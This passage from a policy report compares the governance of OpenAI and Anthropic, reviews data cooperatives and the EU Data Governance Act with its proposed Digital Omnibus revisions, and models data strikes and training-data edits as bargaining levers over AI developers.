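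People harmed by the company can't enforce the balance, though they can sue on other grounds, such as product liability. Delaware law also lets a company abandon the PBC form by an ordinary shareholder vote once the board has proposed the change, unless the charter requires more. At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to consent to any change in the mission. At Anthropic, the founders' share could decide an ordinary vote, but directors elected by the trust could refuse to propose the change if they held a majority of the board.

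State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI's nonprofit gives the company a public enforcer that an ordinary public benefit corporation lacks. The attorneys general used this authority to obtain the 2025 control terms. Their authority comes from the charity's ownership of the company and would have existed with or without a profit cap.

### Checking investors and checking the company

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
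| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints most of the directors | The Foundation's board | The trustees |
| Who chooses those people | The Foundation's existing directors | The existing trustees |
| Who can end the arrangement | The Foundation's board, after notice to the states | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Who can stop a release on safety grounds | The Foundation's safety committee | The company's board and managers |
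| Who enforces the mission from outside | Two state attorneys general | Shareholders with enough stock |

Both companies are well protected against their shareholders. If a group of pension funds wanted either company to release a model early to raise the share price, it could not elect directors who would do so. This protection checks the pursuit of profit, which matters most when safety is expensive.

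Limiting profit does little to check the power of a company's own leaders. Executives might decide to keep their best model for internal use, or to change the political views it expresses to hundreds of millions of people, for reasons that have nothing to do with investors. At OpenAI six Foundation directors could intervene, and at Anthropic four company directors could. The public elects none of these directors, and users and employees don't elect the six at OpenAI either.

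The trustees and the Foundation's outside directors may be wiser than shareholders and more careful than a legislature under pressure from lobbyists, and a small group can act quickly. But taking power from investors makes that group more powerful, since nobody with a large financial stake can remove it, even for incompetence. The main outside check on OpenAI's directors is an attorney general, who can sue if the Foundation abandons its purpose. That purpose, "benefits all of humanity", is broad enough to cover most of what the directors are likely to decide.

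## How data cooperatives have fared

The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic leave the main decisions to a few directors whom the public does not elect. A data cooperative gives every member a vote, but that vote matters little unless the cooperative survives and holds data that others want. Few seem to have done both. *From Theory to Action* (Nicole, 2025) reports that 16 specialists interviewed by two American nonprofits in late 2024 agreed that data cooperatives "remain rare and often limited in scale".

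### The broadest evidence

*What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives?* (Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong, 2025) examines six data cooperatives to find out why some last and others close. It concludes that survival may depend on funding, a favourable setting, whether the cooperative gives people enough reason to join, and how far it relies on large companies' platforms and technology. Six cases can't show how often data cooperatives close or which of these factors matters most.

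The best numbers cover platform cooperatives in general, which run a website or app that connects different kinds of users and belong to the people who work through it or use it. *Unlocking the Power of Digital Commons* (Bühler, Calzada and colleagues, 2023) treats data cooperatives as a type of platform cooperative. For *Mapping Platform Cooperatives* (2025), Tortorici sent a survey to about 245 organisations and received 86 replies. Only 27 came from active platform cooperatives, and only three of those listed data among their main activities.

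| Amount | Cooperatives with this revenue in 2023 | Cooperatives with this much investment since they began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $100,000 | 17 | 14 |
| $100,001 to $500,000 | 2 | 6 |
| $500,001 to $1 million | 2 | 4 |
| More than $1 million | 6 | 3 |

Fourteen of the 27 cooperatives took in $50,000 or less in 2023, too little to employ one experienced software engineer in most rich countries. The six with revenue above $1 million sold taxi rides, software and cloud services, web maps or stock media. One cooperative in the survey did sell data, about organisations in the "solidarity economy". It had between 11 and 50 members and no more than $100,000 in revenue.

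Membership varied more than income. Of the 22 platform cooperatives that reported their membership, six had ten members or fewer, six had 11 to 50, eight had 101 to 5,000, and two were federations. Fifteen of the 27 ranked access to finance as their biggest problem. Their money came mainly from worker-members, grants, donations and crowdfunding, and almost none came from banks or venture capitalists.

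The survey probably makes the sector look healthier than it is, because closed organisations rarely answer questionnaires. Tortorici also found more than 60 organisations that had failed or become inactive. That number doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many platform cooperatives have ever started.

### Health data in Switzerland and Catalonia

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative that lets people choose who may use their health data, has been active since 2015, according to *Visions and Challenges in Managing and Preserving Data* (2018). In its pollen project, several thousand people with hay fever recorded their symptoms in an app and could share them with researchers.

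Research projects pay MIDATA to run the apps, storage and consent system. MIDATA does not pay people for their data, and as a not-for-profit cooperative it does not distribute a surplus to members. Its founders thought payment would attract people for the wrong reasons and put pressure on those who needed money. Not paying avoids the worry that poorer members would sell their privacy, but it also removes one reason to join.

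People can open a MIDATA account and contribute data without becoming members, but only members vote. Someone who opens an account to track her hay fever may have no interest in electing a board, and may stop using the account when the project ends. MIDATA therefore has to recruit again for each new study. *Visions and Challenges in Managing and Preserving Data* lists a one-time fee and many early adopters as requirements for cooperative health systems. These requirements conflict because a fee discourages early adopters, and researchers have little reason to pay for access while the pool is small.

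Salus Coop, founded in Catalonia in 2017, focused more on the terms on which people give data. Its licence allows health research by public institutions, universities and foundations, but not commercial use. Researchers must protect donors' identities and make their results available free of charge, and donors can withdraw. A patient who would never read a 20-page consent form can give data on terms that a group she trusts has worked out.

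The licence also excludes the richest buyers, such as drug companies, which might pay far more for patient records than universities could. That leaves grants and partnerships with public bodies to cover Salus Coop's costs. The regional health system already gives public researchers in Catalonia access to records with names removed, which cover far more people than a new cooperative could recruit. Salus Coop can offer explicit consent and information that hospitals don't collect, such as data from fitness trackers, but these are useful to fewer studies.

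Both cooperatives give contributors more say over who uses their data than an ordinary health app does. Neither is known to have changed how a large technology company uses health data or to have earned its members significant income.

### Driver's Seat and the market for gig workers' data

Driver's Seat, which started in the United States in 2019, had a more commercial plan. People who drove or delivered for companies such as Uber used its app to record their trips, hours and earnings. The app showed them which companies and kinds of trip paid best. Drivers got the service free, and the cooperative sold combined data to local governments, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). DRK Foundation's *Driver's Seat* says that governments could use the data to plan transport, write policy and enforce rules.

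The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mozilla Foundation both supported the cooperative. Rockefeller praised its data science in *Using Data to Boost Incomes and Agency*, and Mozilla profiled it in *gig workers find solidarity through data*. Selling data apparently did not bring in enough to replace their support.

Driver's Seat appears to have stopped operating as an independent business around the start of 2024 and doesn't seem to have publicly explained why. Its March 2024 entry in the Platform Co-op Directory describes the project in the past tense, gives its stage as "reflection and introspection", and lists funding and competition for market share as its challenges. Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025) wrote in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* that Driver's Seat was "now at" the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research project at Princeton University.

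The directory lists only ten members. If that is right, nearly all the drivers who supplied data had no vote. But the entry may be unreliable, because it also lists the cooperative as having operated for eight years, which doesn't fit a start in 2019.

Driver's Seat may have struggled in large part because it chose city governments as customers. New York and Chicago already require ride-hailing companies to disclose data, according to *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025). A city with that power gets records from the whole industry without paying drivers for them, while Driver's Seat could offer only the trips of people who had installed its app. Its data might still have shown information the companies left out, such as how long drivers waited between trips, but few city governments have much money to buy such data.

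Calacci and colleagues describe a project that used similar data for a different purpose. In 2023, a labour union in Colorado failed to get a ride-hailing transparency bill passed. Some of its organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The researchers and the union then built FairFare, a tool that estimates a company's "take rate", the share of the passenger's fare that the company keeps. If a passenger pays $30 and the driver gets $18, the take rate is 40%.

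FairFare collected records of more than 76,000 trips from only 45 drivers. Colorado passed a transparency law in 2024, and organisers told the researchers that FairFare had influenced both its wording and its passage. They were judging their own campaign, and the bill might have passed without the data. Even so, this is the clearest example here of pooled data helping to win a decision that binds large companies. A union with a research grant achieved this, rather than a data cooperative.

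FairFare needed far less data than Driver's Seat because it used the data differently. A city planning its roads wants to know about most trips, but good evidence from a few dozen drivers may change a legislator's mind. The union also had members and political contacts before it had any data, while Driver's Seat had to build a membership, a product and a market at the same time.

Either kind of organisation has difficulty collecting workers' data if the companies resist. Calacci and colleagues report that the Worker Info Exchange in London tried to gather drivers' records by using the drivers' legal right to request them. The companies did not fully comply, and drivers had little legal recourse. Petreski and colleagues found this same dependence on large platforms among data cooperatives.

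### READ-COOP and an AI system that its members own

READ-COOP, based in Austria, builds and sells AI itself. It runs Transkribus, a service that turns images of historical handwriting into searchable text. An archive with 50,000 pages of court records might type out a hundred of them and upload the text with the images. Transkribus trains a model on these examples and uses it to read the remaining pages. The archive can keep the model to itself or share it, so that others working on similar handwriting can start from it.

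READ-COOP's few hundred members are mainly archives, libraries, universities and individual researchers, whereas well over 100,000 people have registered to use Transkribus. Users get a small free allowance and pay for further pages. Many of them therefore both supply the training data and buy the service, so READ-COOP, unlike Driver's Seat, does not need to find an outside buyer. Contributors benefit mostly from a better tool, since the cooperative reinvests its surplus in the service.

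READ-COOP also began with working software. European Union research grants had paid for years of development, including about €8 million for the project that ended in 2019, when the cooperative took over. Its members never had to decide whether to risk their own money on a product that might not work.

Demand for reading old documents limits how far READ-COOP can grow, and many of its customers depend on public budgets. General AI models from the large developers can now read much historical handwriting too, so an archive may no longer need a specialised service. READ-COOP can compete on its accuracy in reading unusual scripts, on privacy and on its members' say over prices and features. But a model for reading manuscripts costs far less than a leading general model, so READ-COOP's survival is not evidence that a cooperative could build a rival to ChatGPT.

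### How The Drivers Cooperative lost its app

The Drivers Cooperative in New York is a ride-hailing business, not a data cooperative, but its history shows how members can own an organisation and still lose control of its technology. For *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, Tortorici (2026) interviewed its founders, drivers and staff during a crisis in 2024.

The cooperative launched publicly in 2021. By 2022 it had recruited more than 9,000 drivers, who completed 165,000 trips and brought in $6.1 million that year. That averages about 18 trips per recruit, so the cooperative can't have been a main source of work for most of them. It had initially raised about $300,000, and another $1.6 million through crowdfunding.

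To compete with Uber and Lyft, the cooperative needed an app that could match riders with nearby drivers in real time, plan routes and track each car. It spent $600,000 on development in 2022 alone. According to a later internal message, engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, about as much as the cooperative had left after paying drivers, so nothing remained for dispatchers, accounts or support.

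Engineers in New York typically charged $150 to $200 an hour, while drivers earned roughly $20 to $40. At $175 an hour, $50,000 buys about 286 hours of engineering, which is less than two people working full time for a month. Two engineers could hardly build an app to match Uber's. The engineers were asking for ordinary market pay, but each hour of their work cost as much as a driver earned in several hours.

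The dispute grew worse when faults in the app lost drivers rides. Brokers who passed on subcontracted work could also withhold payment because the app could not verify completed trips. Drivers blamed the engineers and managers, while the engineers complained about their workload. Nine members of the operations and platform team signed a resignation letter in June 2022, and a second letter followed in May 2023. Erik Forman, a co-founder who had led the app's development, left the board that October.

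The remaining drivers stopped paying for a Google service that the app needed. They used another company's software to take subcontracted trips for disabled passengers. Forman and the engineers kept working on the app through a new company and offered it to drivers in other cities. Tortorici describes the result as "a cooperative without an app, and an app without a cooperative". By the summer of 2024, fewer than 50 people drove for the New York cooperative full time, and about 50 more drove occasionally.

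The drivers could not use their votes to make the engineers stay or to replace what the engineers knew. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a similar problem when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. A data cooperative that depends on a few engineers to run its storage and consent systems could face the same problem.

Lack of money may not have been the only cause. Khafagy (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of NYC’s Driver-Owned Ride-Share*, blames mismanagement, broken promises and power struggles. Tortorici also heard complaints about secrecy and badly drafted rules, but does not try to settle whether they mattered more than the lack of capital. The two explanations are compatible, since a cooperative with more money could have survived more mistakes.

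The cooperative stayed open. It elected a new board in September 2024, and a year later its members were connected to the app again. The founders also point to political results. They helped write a New York bill on electric vehicles for drivers, but legislators had only introduced the bill, not passed it. A sister cooperative in Colorado helped get the state's registration fee for ride-hailing companies cut from $115,000 to $16,000, which makes it easier for small competitors to start.

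Nicole and colleagues report that User Cooperative, a startup building a member-owned web browser, will not let members vote until it has 1.5 million members and $15 million in cumulative revenue. The founders say this protects against an early takeover. The delay might prevent a fight like the one in New York, but members will not get a vote unless the cooperative reaches both thresholds.

### Growing by federation

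Defenders of cooperatives reply that no single cooperative has to become large. Nicole and colleagues recommend "scaling out", in which many independent cooperatives share technology, standards and bargaining power while each keeps its own members and votes. Bühler and colleagues, including CIP co-founder Divya Siddarth, had proposed a similar approach in 2023, with shared digital platforms for small businesses and communities.

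Nicole and colleagues' main example is rural electricity in the United States. More than 900 cooperatives supply power across over half of the country's land area, and member-owned utilities serve 42 million people. But an electric cooperative usually owns the only power lines in its area, so its customers can't easily leave. Electric cooperatives also had help from federal loans, as Nicole and colleagues acknowledge. A data cooperative has no such monopoly, and so far it has had no comparable public support.

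CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle delivery cooperatives that began in Paris in 2017, is a closer test. Its members own and govern a shared delivery platform. Tortorici counts around 40 member cooperatives, while Democracy at Work's *they just kept riding* reports more than 70 in at least 12 countries. The lower figure is safer because Democracy at Work campaigns for worker ownership. CoopCycle has lasted nine years in a business where many companies with far more money have failed.

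The CoopCycle federation's software licence allows commercial use only by worker-owned businesses, which stops a large delivery company from copying the software. Each cooperative runs the platform on its own servers. This protects local control but also means the federation mainly shares software. To sell or withhold their data as a group, members would first have to agree to pool it and let someone negotiate for all of them.

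Sharing software addresses the problem that split The Drivers Cooperative. Ten cooperatives that shared an app costing $50,000 a month would pay $5,000 each. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the app would have to handle different fare rules, licences and airport access in each city.

The New York engineers tried to build this kind of network by forming Driver Systems, which aimed to give any group of drivers the technology to start a cooperative, according to The Workers Lab's *Innovator Update*. Drivers in Minneapolis used the app for recruitment, and the Colorado cooperative launched with a version of it in September 2024. But the Colorado cooperative suspended its service the following April because of technical faults, according to Denver7's *Drivers Cooperative Colorado relaunches with new app and expanded services*. Westword reported that these included broken notifications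 and inaccurate maps. The cooperative restarted in July with an app from TADA, a ride-hailing company in Singapore. Sharing the original app had divided its cost among cooperatives but also exposed them to the same defects. The Colorado drivers now depend on an outside company for the technology they had hoped to own.

Federations have done better where the members are established businesses. More than 950 American utility and broadband cooperatives own the National Information Solutions Cooperative, which supplies their billing and other software and is adding AI tools. These members have customers and steady income, so they can pay for software before it is perfect. Werling (2026), in *Data Cooperatives As Data Trusts*, studied one cooperative for managing industrial coolants and one for architects, and likewise found cooperatives well suited to sharing data in industries made up of small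 and medium-sized firms. A firm can gain from comparing its costs with those of similar firms even if nobody outside buys the data.

The Credit Union Data Exchange, formed in 2023, goes further and pools data. American credit unions, which are customer-owned banks, contribute records with identifying details removed. They use the combined data to compare their performance and spot trends that one small institution would miss. The exchange can also sell access to approved outsiders, such as retailers and investors, and share the income with the credit unions. It can draw on about 4,500 credit unions with 142 million members, so it could become much larger than any cooperative that recruits people one at a time. It is still too new to judge. Nicole and colleagues published a description of it by a researcher at one of its founding organisations, but the description gives no figures for income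 or participation.

The exchange's size would somewhat reduce members' control. Credit union executives hold every seat on its board. A customer whose records are in the pool can vote for her own credit union's directors, but not directly on who may buy access to the data or what they may do with it.

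## How laws creating data intermediaries have fared

MIDATA, Driver's Seat and most other data cooperatives had to win people's trust without a law written for them. The European Union tried to provide one in May 2022 by adopting the Data Governance Act. The Act sets common rules for data intermediaries, in the hope that people and companies will trust them enough to share data. The Czech Telecommunication Office, a national regulator, describes the Act's aim in *Data intermediation services providers* as "redistributing data away from entities with excessive data concentration".

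The Act has produced few intermediaries so far. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that only 27 had registered by November 2025, whereas the Commission originally forecast 100 to 150.

### What the Act asks of an intermediary

The Act covers services that connect people or companies that have data with an open-ended number of others who want to use it, such as a website where any farmer could offer soil measurements to any seed company. It exempts closed groups, such as a private exchange among five carmakers, and services that mainly deal in copyrighted works.

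An intermediary has to be neutral. It may charge for arranging an exchange, but it can't sell the data on its own account or use it to develop its own products, as the European Commission explains on its public register. If the company behind the farm website also sells harvest forecasts, it has to run the website through a separate legal entity, and it can't use the farmers' measurements to improve its forecasts. It also can't charge farmers less for the website if they buy the forecasts. These rules stop the owner of a marketplace from using its customers' data to compete with them.

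The formal process for starting such a service is fairly simple. The provider must notify a national authority but can start without waiting for a decision, according to the recitals reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. If the authority confirms that the provider meets the requirements, it may use an official label and logo.

The Act lists data cooperatives as one of three kinds of intermediary, alongside services for companies and services for individuals. It describes them as organisations of individuals, sole traders or small and medium-sized businesses. They help members understand their choices, let them discuss the conditions for using their data, and negotiate terms before members agree. The voice-recording cooperative in the earlier example would do all of this.

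The Act doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate with a cooperative, and it holds cooperatives to the same neutrality rules as commercial marketplaces. Those rules prevent an intermediary from training models on the data it passes on, whereas READ-COOP's business depends on training models on its users' pages. An intermediary must also give buyers fair and non-discriminatory access to its service, so a cooperative probably couldn't exclude a particular developer on its own initiative to gain leverage, although members could still refuse to license their recordings to that developer.

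### Data altruism

The Act has a separate category, data altruism, for people and companies that give data to a good cause without seeking a reward, though they may receive compensation for their costs. For example, a patient might let researchers use her fitness-tracker records to study heart disease, through an organisation that collects such gifts. To register, the organisation must be a nonprofit, be open about its work and protect the people who give data. Salus Coop's licence for health research follows much the same idea.

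Respondents to a European Commission consultation named administrative or legal complexity as the biggest obstacle to data altruism, followed by low trust and a lack of secure funding. The Act required governments to report on their policies for encouraging data altruism, a duty the Commission now calls ineffective.

Even a successful data altruism scheme would do little to limit concentrated power. Donors give up payment by definition, and eligibility depends on the purpose rather than on who uses the data, so a large drug company's heart research could qualify. Donors can choose the purpose and withdraw consent, which gives each some control over their own data, but they don't bargain with the user as a group.

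### Who registered

The register had grown to 33 providers by May 2026. Two thirds of them were in France (12) and the Netherlands (10). Belgium had three, Finland, Spain and Sweden had two each, and Austria and Hungary had one each. The other 19 member states, including Germany and Italy, had none.

The register doesn't list providers' legal forms, so it can't show how many are cooperatives. None of the 33 providers has "cooperative" or an equivalent in its name. Several names contain the local abbreviation for a limited company, and two Dutch names begin with "Stichting" (foundation). Others, such as Space Data Marketplace and Real Data 4 Real Estate, suggest services for businesses rather than associations of individuals.

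The number of providers is also a poor measure of their importance. A single intermediary with ten million active users would matter more than 150 with hardly any. The register doesn't record how many people use each service or how much data passes through it.

### Whether the rules were too burdensome

The European Commission blames the low number of registered providers partly on governments. In May 2024 it began legal proceedings against 18 member states that had not told it which authority would enforce the Act, and six still had not done so in November 2025. The Dutch record supports this explanation. The country's consumer and markets authority gained its enforcement powers only in November 2024, according to ACM's *Data Governance Act*, and eighteen months later ten Dutch providers had registered.

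The Commission also blames the rules. Half of the respondents at a meeting of its expert board on data said that having to set up a separate legal entity was especially burdensome. Providers complained that they couldn't enrich data or combine it across industries, services that customers might pay for. One medium-sized company said that splitting off its intermediation business would add more than €1 million in overhead.

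The Commission's estimate is much lower. It estimates that a typical intermediary has fixed costs of €250,000 a year, including about €40,000 for the separate entity, which costs another €2,125 to set up. Removing the requirement for a separate entity would therefore cut first-year costs by about 17%. The Commission assumes that each 10% cut in costs attracts 8% to 14% more providers, and concludes that the change would bring in 21 to 36 new ones.

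That conclusion depends on starting from 150 providers, the top of the original forecast. Starting from the 27 that had registered, the same assumptions give only four to six new providers. Six more providers joined the register between November 2025 and May 2026 with the old rules still in place. The Commission's estimate that the industry would save €6 million a year also assumes 150 providers. With 27, the saving would be about €1.1 million.

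A lack of customers could easily matter more than these costs. If an intermediary keeps 5% of the value of each deal, it needs deals worth €5 million a year to cover fixed costs of €250,000. Without the separate entity, it would still need €4.2 million, which is a lot for a service few people have heard of.

Austria charges nothing to register, according to USP's *Registration of data intermediation services*, a page on the government's portal for businesses, but it had only one registered provider. This suggests that the paperwork was not the main deterrent. It doesn't refute the complaint about burdens, because providers still face compliance costs after registering.

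### Whether anyone wanted the service

The Commission's staff accept that the market is immature and that few people know about intermediaries. The digital rights network EDRi argues in *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that most data sharing takes place outside the Act's mechanisms, and that the Commission never established what stops people from using them. If EDRi is right, lighter rules may lower costs for the few existing providers without attracting many customers.

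Companies that want to exchange data can often sign a contract with each other. The official count of intermediaries may also be too low, because some companies may already use ones that have not registered. France's regulator told the Commission that services seemed to be using the closed-group exemption to avoid the Act's duties. But if providers are trying to avoid registering, they evidently don't think the label would bring in enough business to justify those duties.

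Demand for a service that helps people bargain over their data is harder to judge, because hardly anyone has been able to use one. Each person stands to gain too little money for many to join, and people who want control over their data would join only if they believed the intermediary could provide it.

### Whether people can delegate their data rights

A cooperative can bargain well only if it can commit its members to accepting or refusing a deal. European data protection law makes this difficult because it gives rights over personal data to each individual. In 2021 the European Parliament's civil liberties committee wrote that, for personal data, intermediaries "cannot and should not substitute data subjects". But it thought intermediaries could pool and process non-personal data, such as readings from factory machines, as a service.

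The final Act leaves somewhat more room than the committee's position. Under the Commission's first draft, people could not delegate their data protection rights to a cooperative. The adopted text only prevents them from waiving those rights. So a member can presumably let a cooperative send a request on her behalf, but she can't give up her right to change her mind later.

Suppose a developer agrees to pay the voice-recording cooperative $5 million for all 100,000 members' recordings. The cooperative can negotiate the price and recommend the deal, but if the law requires consent for that use, each member still has to give it and can withdraw it later. If only 30,000 consent, the cooperative can't deliver the other 70,000 members' recordings. Because the cooperative can't guarantee delivery, the developer has good reason to offer less.

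This protects people from a cooperative that makes a bad deal in their name. It also means a member who never reads her messages adds nothing to the group's bargaining power, whereas a labour union can often agree a wage for workers who never attend a meeting.

The limits on delegation can't fully explain the low number of registrations, because they apply to personal data and intermediaries for business data haven't flourished either. Even when the law lets individuals act through an organisation, companies may resist, as the Worker Info Exchange in London found. Weak demand and late enforcement probably explain more of the low number. The limits on delegation do help explain why an intermediary for individuals would struggle to bargain even if many people joined.

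### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a lighter version of its rules into the Data Act. The EU's member governments then revised the text in the Council. Their revisions appear in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from 29 May.

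| Subject | Data Governance Act | Council draft, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registering as an intermediary | Compulsory | Voluntary, in return for the official label |
| Offering other services | Only through a separate legal entity | Through a functionally separate unit, with an exemption for small firms |
| Encouraging data altruism | National policies, a rulebook and a common consent form | None of these required |

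Under the draft, the company behind the farm website could sell forecasts without creating a second legal entity, and could use a farmer's data to produce a forecast the farmer had asked for. It still couldn't use the data for anything else or make the website's price depend on whether a farmer used the forecasts. An intermediary that helps individuals exercise their rights would have to act in their best interest. This duty resembles a trustee's, but individuals would still decide whether to consent.

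The draft also bars "gatekeepers", the largest platforms under EU competition rules, from registering as intermediaries if they offer other services too, as all of them do. This would deny the label to the companies whose power worries supporters of intermediaries. But registration would be voluntary, so a gatekeeper could run a data marketplace without the label or the neutrality duties, though data protection and competition law would still apply. A registered company that kept breaking the rules would lose its label and its place on the register.

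EDRi wants registration to stay compulsory for this reason. The European Commission concedes that its change could reduce oversight and users' trust, but expects the effect to be small because the market is small. That expectation is reasonable for now, but if intermediaries became important, the largest would have the most to gain from staying outside the rules.

The Council draft would also allow governments to fund intermediaries and altruism organisations that are legally separate from the state, though it doesn't provide any funding itself. American electric cooperatives grew with the help of federal loans, so public money could matter more to a new cooperative than saving the cost of a second legal entity.

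Another part of the Omnibus could weaken data cooperatives more than these changes help them. The European Commission proposed to confirm that developers may train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that people's rights don't outweigh. People would have an unconditional right to object. Suppose a company holds recordings of 100,000 customers, of whom 10% respond to any message about their data. The company could use recordings of at most 10,000 customers if it needed their consent, but at least 90,000 if they had to object instead. A cooperative could organise mass objections, but it would have to persuade tens of thousands of customers to act to match the effect of a consent rule.

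EU member governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl reports that they kept both legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and the right to object (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

Parliament assigned the proposal jointly to its industry and civil liberties committees, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Their June draft report included new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament as a whole still had no position in late October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Rudl expected one in February 2027. Parliament and the Council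 can negotiate a final text only after Parliament adopts its position, so the 2022 Act remains in force.

More registrations after the change would be weak evidence that the old rules had limited the market, because a label that is easier to earn will probably attract more applicants even if no more data is shared. The number of people and companies using intermediaries, and the terms they get, would be a better test.

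### Easier sharing and collective bargaining

The Act is mainly meant to make sharing data safer and easier, which doesn't by itself give people bargaining power. If a law let 50 million people send their bank records to any lender with one tap, lenders would compete for customers more easily and some people would get cheaper loans. But each person would still accept or refuse a lender's terms alone.

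No data intermediary in Europe or the United States appears to have combined a very large pool of data with contributors who bargain as a group. The Credit Union Data Exchange could become very large, but it gives the people in its records no direct say over access. Salus Coop, which offers its donors common terms, is much smaller.

Labour unions have come closer to collective bargaining over data, on a small scale. The main examples are the union that campaigned for Colorado's ride-hailing law and the journalists who won a share of *Le Monde*'s AI revenue. Neither group needed a law on data intermediaries, since each already had an organisation that could act for its members. *Le Monde* also depended on its journalists' continuing work as well as on the articles they had already written.

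## Whether pooled data gives bargaining power over AI developers

If all 100,000 people in the voice-recording example withheld their recordings, the developer would lose about $9.9 million, and their cooperative could ask for half of that. Real cooperatives have not come close to recruiting everyone, so their bargaining power depends on how much a developer loses when only some people withhold their data.

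### How many people have to leave

The table uses the same formula as before. The last column assumes that the people who leave bargain as a group and that the developer pays them half of what it would lose without them.

| People who leave | Value left to the developer | Developer's loss | Loss as a share | Payment to each person who left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $9.89 million | $11,000 | 0.1% | $0.54 |
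| 50,000 | $9.80 million | $97,000 | 1% | $0.97 |
| 90,000 | $9.09 million | $810,000 | 8% | $4.50 |
| 99,000 | $5.00 million | $4.9 million | 50% | $24.75 |
| 100,000 | $0 | $9.9 million | 100% | $49.50 |

If half the speakers leave, the developer loses so little that it might not bother to negotiate. Most of the bargaining power comes from the last few thousand people to join. As the cooperative grows from 90% of the speakers to all of them, the payment to each member rises elevenfold.

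A strike also becomes harder to sustain as more people join. Once the developer has only 1,000 recordings left, the next person to return is worth about $2,500 to it, while a striker who stays out can expect $24.75. The developer could offer 1,000 strikers $500 each and still gain much more than it spent.

These figures assume that nobody else has similar recordings. If the developer could buy 1,000 of them from another company for $100,000, even a complete strike would cost it only about $5 million. Bargaining power therefore depends on what share of all the suitable data in the world a strike covers, not just what share of one pool.

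A small group can bargain for more if its data is unique. Suppose 200 of the speakers use a dialect that nobody else in the pool speaks, and a version of the product for that dialect would earn the developer $1 million. If those 200 leave, the developer loses more than it would if 90,000 ordinary speakers left. But if the developer can hire 200 other speakers of the dialect for $500 each, it won't pay the group more than $100,000.

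### Experiments with data strikes

In 2019, researchers simulated data strikes using film ratings from the website MovieLens. They removed the ratings of randomly chosen people, retrained a recommendation system and counted how many of the films people liked it could still pick out. With 1 million ratings from about 6,000 people, a strike by 30% of them wiped out half the benefit of personal recommendations over simple averages. With 20 million ratings, a strike by the same share wiped out 37%.

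Much of that harm fell on the strikers themselves, because the system no longer had data on their tastes. In the larger dataset, people who had not joined the strike lost only 4% of the benefit. A simulated boycott, in which the same people stopped using the service altogether, hurt the service far more than the data strike did. In the smaller dataset, a 30% boycott cut successful recommendations from 77% to 54% of the possible total, while a 30% data strike cut them by less than one percentage point.

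These results are old, and a film recommender is much simpler than a language model. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) tested strikes on an image classifier. They deleted 9,000 of its 25,000 training pictures (36%) in several ways.

| How they chose the pictures | Accuracy after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| No deletion | About 88% |
| At random | 83.2% |
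| Most valuable first, ranked once | 81.6% |
| Most valuable first, ranked again after every 1,000 deletions | 62.7% |

The last result suggests that a well-planned strike could do several times as much damage as a random one. But computing the rankings, which approximate the Shapley value, requires the whole training set and access to the inside of the model, and a cooperative would normally have neither. The tests also left out any response by the developer, such as collecting new pictures. One method of deletion that adjusts the existing model instead of retraining it largely cancelled the effect.

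Cianfarani and Cohen also used a simple mathematical model to show why coordination helps. In their example, a training set contains two kinds of data in roughly equal amounts, and strikers can delete about half of the set. The trained model fails on one of the kinds only if every example of that kind is deleted. Strikers who can count the data know which kind is small enough to erase, so they succeed three times in four. Those who act separately have to guess, and they succeed half the time. Coordination therefore makes the expected damage 1.5 times as large in this example.

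The closest thing to a real data strike is the refusal of many web publishers, since mid-2023, to let AI developers copy their pages. They refuse through robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages they may copy. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares two small language models, one trained on a large collection of web pages and the other on the same collection without the publishers who had refused, which left out 8% of the text. The model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5% on ten tests of general knowledge, and the other averaged 42.8%. Removing 1,158 news sites as well gave a score of 42.6%.

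Much of this is because other sites republish what the original publisher has blocked. When the team respected the refusals, the share of documents in the collection containing a long passage that also appears on the *New York Times* website fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. But the model trained without the refused pages was worse at recalling facts from tables and at resisting false claims, and Fan and colleagues found a clear loss of medical knowledge when major medical publishers were missing. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, so the size of these effects may be different for the largest developers.

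People can also change data instead of withdrawing it. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied 125 edits that volunteers made to Wikipedia articles to add information about animal welfare. The researchers trained a small language model further on passages from these edits, mixed with an equal number of ordinary Wikipedia passages. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare all came from the edits. For other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten came from the edits, about what chance would produce.

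The edits made up half of this training material but would be a tiny part of what a leading developer uses. The team also measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot tells its users. Gnauck also belongs to the group that made the edits. Still, the result fits the arithmetic of the rare dialect, since a small group had the most effect on a narrow subject that few others write about.

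Coordination is hard to keep up, though. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that such campaigns weaken when participants carry out the plan inconsistently, especially if they mislabel the data. It suggests that organisers may do better to train a small group well than to recruit a large one.

### What developers can use instead

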